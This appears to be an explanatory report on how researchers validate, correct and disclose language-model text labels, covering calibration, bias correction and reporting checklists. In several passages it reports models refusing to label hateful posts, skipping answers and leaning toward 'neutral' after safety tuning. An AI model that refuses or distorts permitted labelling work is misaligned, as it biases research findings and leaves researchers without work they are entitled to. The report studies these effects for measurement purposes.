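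Reading equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts was a mistake in this example, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged posts. Reading 36 flagged posts and 364 unflagged ones would reduce the margin of error to about 1.1 points without any extra reading. Even then, a researcher would need many more human labels to tell whether hate speech had risen from 2% to 2.5%.

### Correcting a comparison between groups

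A correction to the overall percentage doesn't remove differential error from comparisons between groups. Ludwig and colleagues give a formula for a regression in which the label is the outcome:

estimated effect = true effect + effect of the same variable on the model's error

The researcher estimates the last term with a second regression on the human-labelled sample, using the error (model label minus human label) as the outcome. The researcher then subtracts this estimate from the first one.

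A model's labels showed toxicity rates of 26% and 42% in the two equally toxic communities. In the human-labelled samples, the model's average error would be 6 points for the first community and 22 points for the second. Subtracting these errors would give both communities a rate of 20%, removing the false 16-point gap.

With 200 human labels from each community, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 7.7 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take around 3,000 labels from each. A corrected study can therefore miss a real difference, and the LLM hacking paper found that such corrections mostly trade false findings for missed ones. Researchers need a different correction when the label is an explanatory variable instead of the outcome, as in a study of whether toxic comments attract more replies.

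Ludwig and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained annotators had sorted by policy area. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, labelled the same bills using various prompts. The researchers drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and estimated relationships such as whether a sponsor's party predicts a bill's topic. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of model, prompt and relationship.

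Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased. The corrected ones were close to the true values on average, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. For every combination tested, the corrected estimates were also more accurate than estimates based on the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels. However, a bill's topic is easier to label than the stance of a sarcastic tweet, so the gain in precision may be smaller for political posts.

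Without human labels, a researcher can't tell which of several conflicting results to believe. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as positive, negative or neutral, with nine prompts each, and tested whether the labels were related to later stock returns. The size and even direction of the relationship changed with the model and prompt. They also prove that uncorrected labels can be relied on in every possible study only if the model matches the human label on every text. Averaging several models' labels doesn't solve this problem, because the models' training data overlaps and their errors tend to go in the same direction, as they did with the Weibo posts.

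The correction also gives researchers less reason to try prompts until one produces the finding they want, since corrected estimates center on the same true value regardless of the prompt. Some temptation remains, because some estimates will still be too high or too low by chance. Researchers can use human labels to choose the best model and prompt, but they should set aside separate labels for the correction.

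### Asking models how confident they are

Researchers could get more from human labels if they could direct annotators to the texts that a model is likely to mislabel. The model's confidence scores seem a natural way to find those texts, although alignment often makes the scores less reliable. Ibrahim and Zaki tested how reliable the scores are on 7,977 texts from 18 of the tasks that Ziems and colleagues had assembled.

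Because the 19 language-model APIs returned no usable token probabilities, Ibrahim and Zaki added a line to each prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This request had little effect on typical accuracy. For 55% of the texts, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number instead of an estimate.

They compared these models with Jev, a "decision model" that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A decision model receives a question and a list of permitted labels, and returns one label, a probability for every label and a confidence score. It doesn't write text, so label extraction can't fail, and Jev never returned an invalid answer. Labelling the full set cost $0.21 with Jev and $0.34 to $62.99 with the language models.

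Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, by a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points. The other three tasks, including stance and implicit hate speech, were pilots that Ibrahim and Zaki left out of their headline results. The table shows calibration error (lower is better), with macro-F1 in brackets. The implicit hate task was to sort posts into six types, and the ideology task was to label short political texts.

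| Model | Median of 15 main tasks | Stance | Ideology | Implicit hate | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.153 (65.5) | 0.135 (60.4) | 0.106 (59.7) | 0.514 (30.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.107 (70.0) | 0.084 (59.7) | 0.061 (50.1) | 0.532 (27.7) |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.138 (73.4) | 0.124 (63.3) | 0.210 (43.9) | 0.538 (26.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 0.207 (74.2) | 0.249 (64.3) | 0.200 (55.0) | 0.582 (31.4) |
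| gpt-oss-120b | 0.287 | 0.160 (74.3) | 0.204 (60.6) | 0.397 (35.6) | 0.575 (24.0) |

Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19 language models. It beat 16 of them but lost to Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Earlier research had found that models are usually overconfident when they state their confidence in words. The Claude results suggest that this has improved in at least one company's models. Sonnet's lead depends partly on how the researchers grouped the answers. When they put an equal number of answers in each group, Sonnet fell slightly behind Jev, while Opus stayed ahead.

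At the other extreme, GPT-5.6 Luna labeled 86% of the texts in a typical task with a confidence of at least 90%, but only 64% of those labels were right.

The implicit hate results also contain many missing answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no readable label for 266 of the 498 posts, and Mistral Medium gave none for 368. Ibrahim and Zaki write that they excluded such answers, but their published counts match the accuracy figures only if missing answers count as errors. If so, Haiku was right on about 55% of the posts it did label, compared with about 60% for Opus. Unless Haiku skipped the hardest posts, the gap between their overall accuracy figures, 25.5% and 59.8%, therefore comes mostly from missing answers rather than less accurate labelling.

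The study doesn't report how many of these replies were refusals. In some, the model may have answered that none of the six types fit. When the researchers forced Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose from a fixed list, its invalid answers on this task fell from 24 to 1, so an external filter probably hadn't blocked most of them.

### Confident mistakes on political and hateful text

A model with good average calibration can still make serious errors on a sensitive topic. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest median calibration error, but its error on stance, which the median did not include, was more than twice as high.

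The same thing can happen within a single collection, because calibration error groups posts by confidence, not subject. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts with 90% confidence. It is right on 95% of the 800 posts about sport and 70% of the 200 about politics. Overall, it is right on 760 + 140 = 900 posts, or 90%, so its calibration error is zero. A researcher who trusted the confidence score would expect 20 mistakes among the political posts, but there would be 60.

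Empathy was the clearest failure in Ibrahim and Zaki's test. The models had to judge whether a reply in an online support conversation explored the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. Each answer was correct for a third of the replies, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Jev was at least 90% confident in its labels for 78% of the replies, but only 38% of those labels were right.

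Jev chose "not at all" for 422 of the 498 replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same tendency, and no model in the study did well on the task. The pattern resembles neutrality bias, although the conversations weren't political. Jev also overused the default answer when predicting whether an online conversation would turn hostile. It answered "no" for 438 of 500 conversations and missed 201 of the 250 that turned hostile. That task is hard because the hostile comments come later, but Jev was highly confident about most of its answers.

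If a safety-tuned model confidently labels partisan posts neutral, a researcher who checks only low-confidence labels will miss these errors. Training that makes a model choose "neutral" more often could plausibly also make it confident in that label.

Model confidence doesn't show which texts people disagree about, either. For one task, politeness, the researchers had separate ratings from five people for each text. None of the six models tested was less confident about the texts the raters disagreed about, and two were very slightly more confident about them.

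A small set of human labels can improve calibration through temperature scaling, which adjusts every confidence score c with a single number T:

ln(new c / (1 − new c)) = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the temperature, T, from the three pilot tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 3.16, which turns a stated confidence of 95% into about 72%. Scaling by this value cut the model's median calibration error on the main tasks from 0.233 to 0.076. Opus's calibration, which was already good, got slightly worse. Temperature scaling changes neither the labels nor the order in which the model ranks posts by confidence, so a confidently mislabelled post stays near the top.

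Researchers also have to check what a "confidence" score measures. In Von, an open decision model, it is the difference between the two highest probabilities. Von's median calibration error was 0.301 with that score and 0.081 with the probability of the chosen label.

### Sending uncertain posts to people

Routing means keeping the labels that a model is confident about and sending the other texts to a person or a stronger model. If researchers kept Jev's labels at 90% confidence or more and people labelled the rest without error, median accuracy would be 94.4%, compared with 61% for Jev alone. People would have to label about 62% of the texts. For every 1,000 texts in the collection, that would cost $31 at 5 cents per human label, or $625 at a dollar per label.

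Sending the uncertain texts to another model is much cheaper, but it doesn't add any human judgement. With a threshold of 80%, Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash together cost 56% as much as Gemini alone and reached a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone. Jev and Claude Haiku 4.5 together cost 27% as much as Haiku alone and were slightly more accurate, because the two models made different mistakes.

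Routing also can't replace a random sample. Suppose a model is confident about 80% of posts and wrongly labels 10% of those posts as neutral. Even if people relabel all the other posts perfectly, 8% of the collection will still have a false neutral label. Design-based supervised learning doesn't allow this kind of routing, because the confident posts have no chance of being labeled by a person (π = 0).

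A researcher can combine the two approaches by sending, for example, 10% of the uncertain posts and 1% of the confident ones to human annotators, then using those sampling probabilities in the correction. Poor confidence scores would then make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

With enough human labels, a researcher could also train a dedicated classifier. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that Ziems and colleagues had trained on labelled examples, still beat the best 2026 language model on 9 of the 17 tasks where Ibrahim and Zaki could compare the two.

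### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections move the result towards what human annotators would have found. If the annotators are biased, as the Austrian coders were towards the Greens, the corrected result will have the same bias. Adding more coders won't remove a bias they all share.

Some "human" labels may also come from language models. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd-workers used language models for their tasks. That estimate came from a writing task in 2023, so the share for labelling could differ. If 40% of the human labels in the Mistral example were copies of Mistral's own, the average gap would shrink from −32.2 to −19.3 points. The corrected prevalence would then be 55.9% instead of 43.0%, and the margin of error would not reflect this bias.

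Hansen proposes a test for cases where reliable human labels aren't available. The model first labels a passage, say as negative. It then writes many new passages that fit that label, following a prompt that describes the original's subject, length and style. Another program converts all the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the new ones are to the original:

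test score = average similarity between the original passage and the passages written from its label

The label passes if this score is about as high as the model's own passages would get when compared with one another. Two other checks must succeed first. The model must nearly always give each passage it wrote the label it wrote it for, and passages written for different labels must clearly differ in meaning.

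The test can catch mistakes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly reported that a passage from a bank's annual filing discussed investments, the label failed the test. Sentiment labels on a three-point scale passed for all five of Hansen's example passages. On a five-point scale, two passages were labeled "mostly negative", but when the model wrote its own "mostly negative" passages, it gave them that label only 5% to 7% of the time. Some results were very close to the threshold, such as the bank filing's negative label, which passed with a score of 0.623 when the minimum was 0.620.

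Hansen also applied the test to sentences from financial news that several people had labelled for their likely effect on a company's share price. In a sample of 100 sentences on which the annotators all agreed, the test accepted 82% of the model's labels, and 92% matched the human labels. In a sample with low agreement, the test accepted 68%, and 65% matched.

Where the model and the human annotators disagreed, the human label was always "neutral", and the model usually chose "positive". Hansen thinks that people tend to choose "neutral" when they are unsure, and that many of these sentences could affect share prices. The neutrality bias that researchers worry about in language models may therefore be in the human labels here. If human annotators overuse "neutral", a correction based on their labels would introduce the bias instead of removing it. But the test can't show that the model was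 right, because it compares the model only with itself.

That limitation matters most when the model's definition differs from the codebook's. For example, a model might regard mild support for repealing Section 230 as neutral. It would then label mildly supportive tweets neutral, and it may also write mildly supportive tweets when asked for neutral ones. The new tweets would resemble the originals and the model would label both the same way, so the error could go undetected. Hansen acknowledges that errors in reading and writing can cancel out, but considers it unlikely because both would have to go wrong systematically. A shared definition could cause this, since the model uses the same learned concept to read and to write.

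The test may not work at all for hate speech. Hansen points out that a model may recognise hate speech correctly but refuse to write the examples the test needs.

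## What researchers disclose and what they should

Readers can look for a safety-tuning effect in a published study only if the researchers say how they produced and checked their labels. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined what researchers report in leading journals. They downloaded 2,143 articles published from 2022 to September 2025 in *PNAS* (psychology papers only), *Nature Human Behaviour* and three political science journals, and searched three sociology journals online. They found 246 articles that contained terms such as "GPT" or "language model". Two coders then kept the papers in which researchers had prompted a model to produce a category or number for a social concept, such as sentiment or ideology.

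Only 27 papers qualified, none of them from the sociology journals. They contained 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 and simulated survey respondents in the other three. The labels were usually important to the paper's argument. Seventeen tasks supplied data for the main analysis of a social science question, and another 21 tested how well a model could do this kind of measurement.

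The papers predate most of the proposed reporting standards, so practice may have improved since. But as Desai and colleagues point out, later researchers are likely to use these early papers as templates.

### What the papers leave out

| What the researchers reported | Papers (of 27) |
|---|---|
| The model | 26 |
| The prompt | 22 |
| Settings that control randomness, such as temperature | 11 |
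| How they handled unusable answers, including refusals | 10 |
| How they extracted a label from the model's reply | 4 |

The figure for models overstates how much researchers disclosed, because they often gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which covers many different models.

Researchers who reported how they handled unusable answers made very different choices. One team discarded texts that triggered a content filter, while another repeated the request until the model gave a number. One paper's analysis suggested that the model refused mainly when the text gave no clear signal, and another showed that removing refusals didn't change its results. These findings may not hold for labeling hate speech, where GPT-5 refused hateful posts about twice as often as harmless ones.

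Some of the 17 papers that don't mention unusable answers may have had none. Readers can't tell these papers from ones that dropped refusals without disclosing it, which is a good reason to report the number of unusable answers even when it is zero.

Many researchers also did not define the concept in their prompts. For 29 of the 50 tasks, the prompt named the concept only in a word or short phrase, such as by asking whether a post is "offensive". Only four tasks had prompts that defined in detail what to include and exclude. If a model has learned an overly broad idea of harm from its safety training, a one-word prompt will not correct it. Readers also have no written definition to check the labels against.

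### How researchers check their labels

Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks in six papers. Five of those tasks produced measurements for the main analysis. In another paper, researchers used a model to label headlines for four concepts but validated the labels for only the most important one.

Researchers usually checked the model's labels by comparing them with another measure of the same concept, which Desai and colleagues call convergent validity. They compared the labels with human data in 30 tasks and with another computer method in 16, some of which also used human data. In eight tasks, researchers used an existing tool, such as a word-counting program, as the standard, and in six of those they didn't check whether the tool worked on their texts.

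Some of the samples that people checked were very small, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. If 20% of the posts in such a sample were harmful, there would be only ten harmful posts. A model that missed three of them would have a measured false benign rate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The sample would also be too small to show whether the model missed more harmful posts about one group than another.

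Desai and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of validation. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind. Besides comparing labels with human judgements, researchers can check whether a model confuses the concept being measured with a related one. In a study of how safe people feel in their neighbourhood, they could give the model complaints about the area that are unrelated to safety. In a stance study, they could compare blunt and mild posts that take the same side. If the model labels only the mild ones neutral, it is partly measuring tone.

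Another suggested check is whether the labels support a prediction from theory, but this check needs more care. In the Austrian manifesto experiment, the models rated the same statement more negatively when it named the Freedom Party. Labels with that bias would easily support a prediction that far-right parties sound more hostile to immigration. The check is more informative when a model's likely bias would push the labels away from the predicted result.

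The other recommendations concern the human labels. Researchers should write a formal codebook, train several annotators, measure their agreement with a statistic that accounts for chance agreement, and label some of the texts themselves. Desai and colleagues want the full definition in the paper, so that readers know what the labels are supposed to measure. They don't insist on including it in the prompt, because detailed definitions sometimes make a model less accurate.

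### What the proposed standards cover

The broadest proposal is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) published in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They developed it with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts votes in rounds. In the first round, 68 experts rated 29 possible items, which the organisers revised and merged into 22. In the second, 80 experts voted on whether to include each one. The 14 items that won more than two thirds of the vote became the core checklist, and the other eight became optional.

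*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, including to label data. *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) sets out a shorter procedure for social scientists. The table compares the three proposals on the information that would help a reader detect a safety-tuning effect. The percentages are the share of the GUIDE-LLM panel that voted to include each item.

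| Information | GUIDE-LLM | LLJ Cards | Lin and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of use | Core (100%) | Yes | Model, but not date |
| Website, API or local copy | Core (85%) | No | No |
| System prompt | Core (87.5%) | Only as part of the prompt | Only as part of the prompt |
| Number and handling of refusals | Only under post-processing (77.5%) | Only under score processing | No |
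| The model's full replies | Optional (66.2%) | No | Yes, if possible |
| Errors for each category | Only under human validation (85%) | Separate results, if appropriate | Overall scores |
| Errors for each group | Optional, under possible bias (60%) | Separate results, if appropriate | No |
| Results from a second model | Optional (48.8%) | Open alternative to a closed model | No |

The first three rows identify the instrument. They matter because a website may be more cautious than an API, and a system prompt can change how a model labels a post. Only the remaining rows could show whether the labels lean in one direction, and the proposals are weakest on those rows. None of the three proposals has a separate item for the number of refusals.

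The GUIDE-LLM panel considered asking about safety filters. In the first round, the item on "additional safety layers" had a positive but fairly low score, and 13% of the experts were indifferent to it, more than for any other item. The organisers merged it into a general item on customisation, which GUIDE-LLM's website summarises as "any fine-tuning or customization". A researcher who sends posts to an unmodified model through an ordinary API could reasonably answer "none" to this item, even if the company's filter blocks a fifth of the posts.

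Full replies would show refusals directly, but the item on full replies missed the core checklist by one vote. Some experts told the organisers that they had voted against items they considered important because those items didn't apply to every kind of study. So the panel didn't necessarily think bias or a second model unimportant, but a researcher can complete the core checklist without looking for either.

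LLJ Cards includes a useful question, missing from the GUIDE-LLM core items, about which combinations of models, prompts and settings the researchers tried before choosing one. The LLM hacking study showed that trying many combinations makes it easy to produce a false finding, so readers should be more sceptical of a result from the 40th prompt tried than of one from the first.

Lin and Zhang recommend using 100 to 200 human-labelled texts to develop the prompt and another 100 to 200 to test it. They also suggest running the same prompt at least 25 times and measuring how well the runs agree, which would reveal unstable labels but not consistently wrong ones. Agreement above 0.9 is excellent. When GPT-4 coded 200 news articles about protests, agreement was 0.93 on whether police were present but only 0.52 on the size of the protest.

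In political science, *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends reporting the exact model, dates, mode of access, settings and prompts, ideally in the main text. It also calls for evidence that the model carried out the study's particular task, so good results elsewhere would not be enough.

Desai and colleagues want journals to require this kind of disclosure, as they do for the questions and sampling methods in survey research. GUIDE-LLM is meant for editors and reviewers as well as authors. Its instructions recommend attaching the completed form to the manuscript but don't require authors to report every item, so the checklist depends on journals to enforce it.

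### A table that would expose a neutral lean

Researchers could report most of the missing information in one small table. In a hypothetical example, people label 300 posts about Section 230, with 100 in each category, and the researchers compare the human labels with the model's.

| Gold label | Model: repeal | Model: neutral | Model: keep | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | 58 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
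| Neutral | 4 | 90 | 4 | 2 |
| Keep | 3 | 14 | 78 | 5 |

The model's accuracy is 226 out of 300, or 75%. If the researchers dropped the 17 posts without a label, they could report 80%. Only the table shows the types of error. The model labelled 44 of the 200 partisan posts as neutral and put only five on the wrong side. It mislabelled posts favouring repeal as neutral about twice as often as posts opposing repeal, so the public would look friendlier to the law than it is.

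A study that compares groups needs one such table for each group. The tables still wouldn't show that safety tuning caused the errors, since a vague definition of "neutral" could produce the same pattern. To investigate the cause, the researchers could label the same 300 posts with a second model trained differently, or with the base and aligned versions of an open model. Agreement between two aligned models would be weak reassurance, as the Weibo posts showed, but people should reread any posts that the models label differently.

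### What nobody outside the company can report

Full disclosure is harder with a closed model, because researchers can report only what the company lets them see. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that companies don't have to announce changes to their models and usually keep their training data private. So a social scientist can't say which refusal examples a model learned from, or whether the company changed them between two versions.

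Even the model's name can be ambiguous. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one version. A general name, or alias, may refer to whichever version the company currently offers, so two researchers can use the same name a few months apart and get different models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, includes a completed GUIDE-LLM form with the warning that "API aliases may change over time". The form also states that the researchers specified no system instructions, which is accurate but can't rule out a hidden message from the company.

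Closed models may also stop offering settings that researchers are supposed to report. GPT-5, for instance, doesn't let users set the temperature. When a company retires a model, nobody else can rerun the study.

In a 2024 study discussed in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), Barrie, Palmer and Spirling compared crowd-workers and language models over repeated rounds for several months. The crowd-workers' results were robust, but the language models' results were fragile. The researchers concluded that research with closed models is neither replicable nor robust, and recommended models with downloadable weights as the closest available option.

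*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* objects that the comparison is asymmetric. It argues that researchers can combine the results of many runs to see whether a model has a stable central tendency and limited variation. Combining runs is a reasonable way to handle random variation, but it doesn't help once a company has replaced the model. The two versions of Claude Opus that judged the same scientific papers so differently would each have looked stable in repeated runs.

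*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* compares closed language models with the licensed software and online services that economists already use, and notes that researchers can save the output of these services. For annotation, this means saving every label and full reply with the text it belongs to. Others could then repeat the statistical analysis after the model is no longer available, count the refusals, and have people relabel a sample.

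Once a model is unavailable, researchers can't find out how it would have labelled a new post, but they can run the same prompt on newer models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes this as the most meaningful kind of replication for this research. If the finding holds across several model families and later versions, losing access to the original model matters less.

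The human labels may stay useful longer than the rest of the record. If researchers publish a random sample of posts with human labels, others can use it to test and correct the labels of any future model. Privacy and copyright can prevent this, particularly for hateful posts by identifiable people or news articles under licence. In those cases, researchers could still publish the error tables.

### Open models and the price of keeping them

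A researcher who downloads a model can store the exact version, share it if the licence allows, and run it years later without a company filter. The output may still vary slightly, since hardware can affect it even at temperature 0. The developer also may not have disclosed how the model was trained, and the weights contain the effects of the safety tuning but don't show which examples the developer used.

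The main argument for closed models has been their accuracy. Lin and Zhang gave GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 the same coding tasks on news articles and asked both to reason step by step.

| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether police were present | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| Size of the protest, in six bands | 48.4% | 36.7% |
| All the listed protest activities | 40.9% | 9.9% |

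Llama sometimes inferred too much. For example, it labeled police as present at the swearing-in of David Duke, a controversial Louisiana legislator, on the grounds that officers would probably attend such an event. The comparison is unfair to open models in general, since Lin and Zhang used a small, compressed model that could run on their own computer.

*Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) predicted that open models would soon approach the closed models of the time on every task. Ibrahim and Zaki's 2026 scores suggest that the remaining gap with newer closed models depends on the task. The open model gpt-oss-120b matched Gemini 3.1 Pro and beat Claude Opus 5 on stance, but did far worse than either on types of implicit hate.

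A researcher labeling stance may lose little or nothing by choosing a model that others can archive, but for implicit hate, using only an open model could mean accepting many more errors in exchange for reproducible results. It would be better to use the closed model for the main analysis, save its replies, and repeat the analysis with an archived open model. LLJ Cards similarly asks researchers who use a proprietary model whether they offer an open alternative.

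### Whether checklists help

Critics argue that reporting checklists create work without improving the research. A researcher can report the exact model, publish the prompt, attach the code and still have a model that labels every ambiguous post neutral. The completed checklist might even make the study look more trustworthy than it is. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that people can game any checklist or fill it in mechanically, and they kept theirs short for that reason. They argue that a reminder is still useful because researchers often omit even basic details such as the model version.

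Disclosure lets other people find errors that the researchers missed. Selvanayagam and Kurti, for example, counted every refusal as hateful in their study of hateful memes. They published this rule along with the number of refusals and the counts for each category, so a reader can remove the refusals, which more than halves the apparent share of hateful memes. Nobody could have done this if the study had reported only the model, the prompt and the final percentage.

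That correction depended on refusal and category counts, which the core items of GUIDE-LLM don't explicitly include, and on someone taking the time to check. Reviewers could check before publication if journals required a table of errors and refusals for each group in the study. Researchers who validate their labels properly already have most of the numbers, so the extra work would be small.
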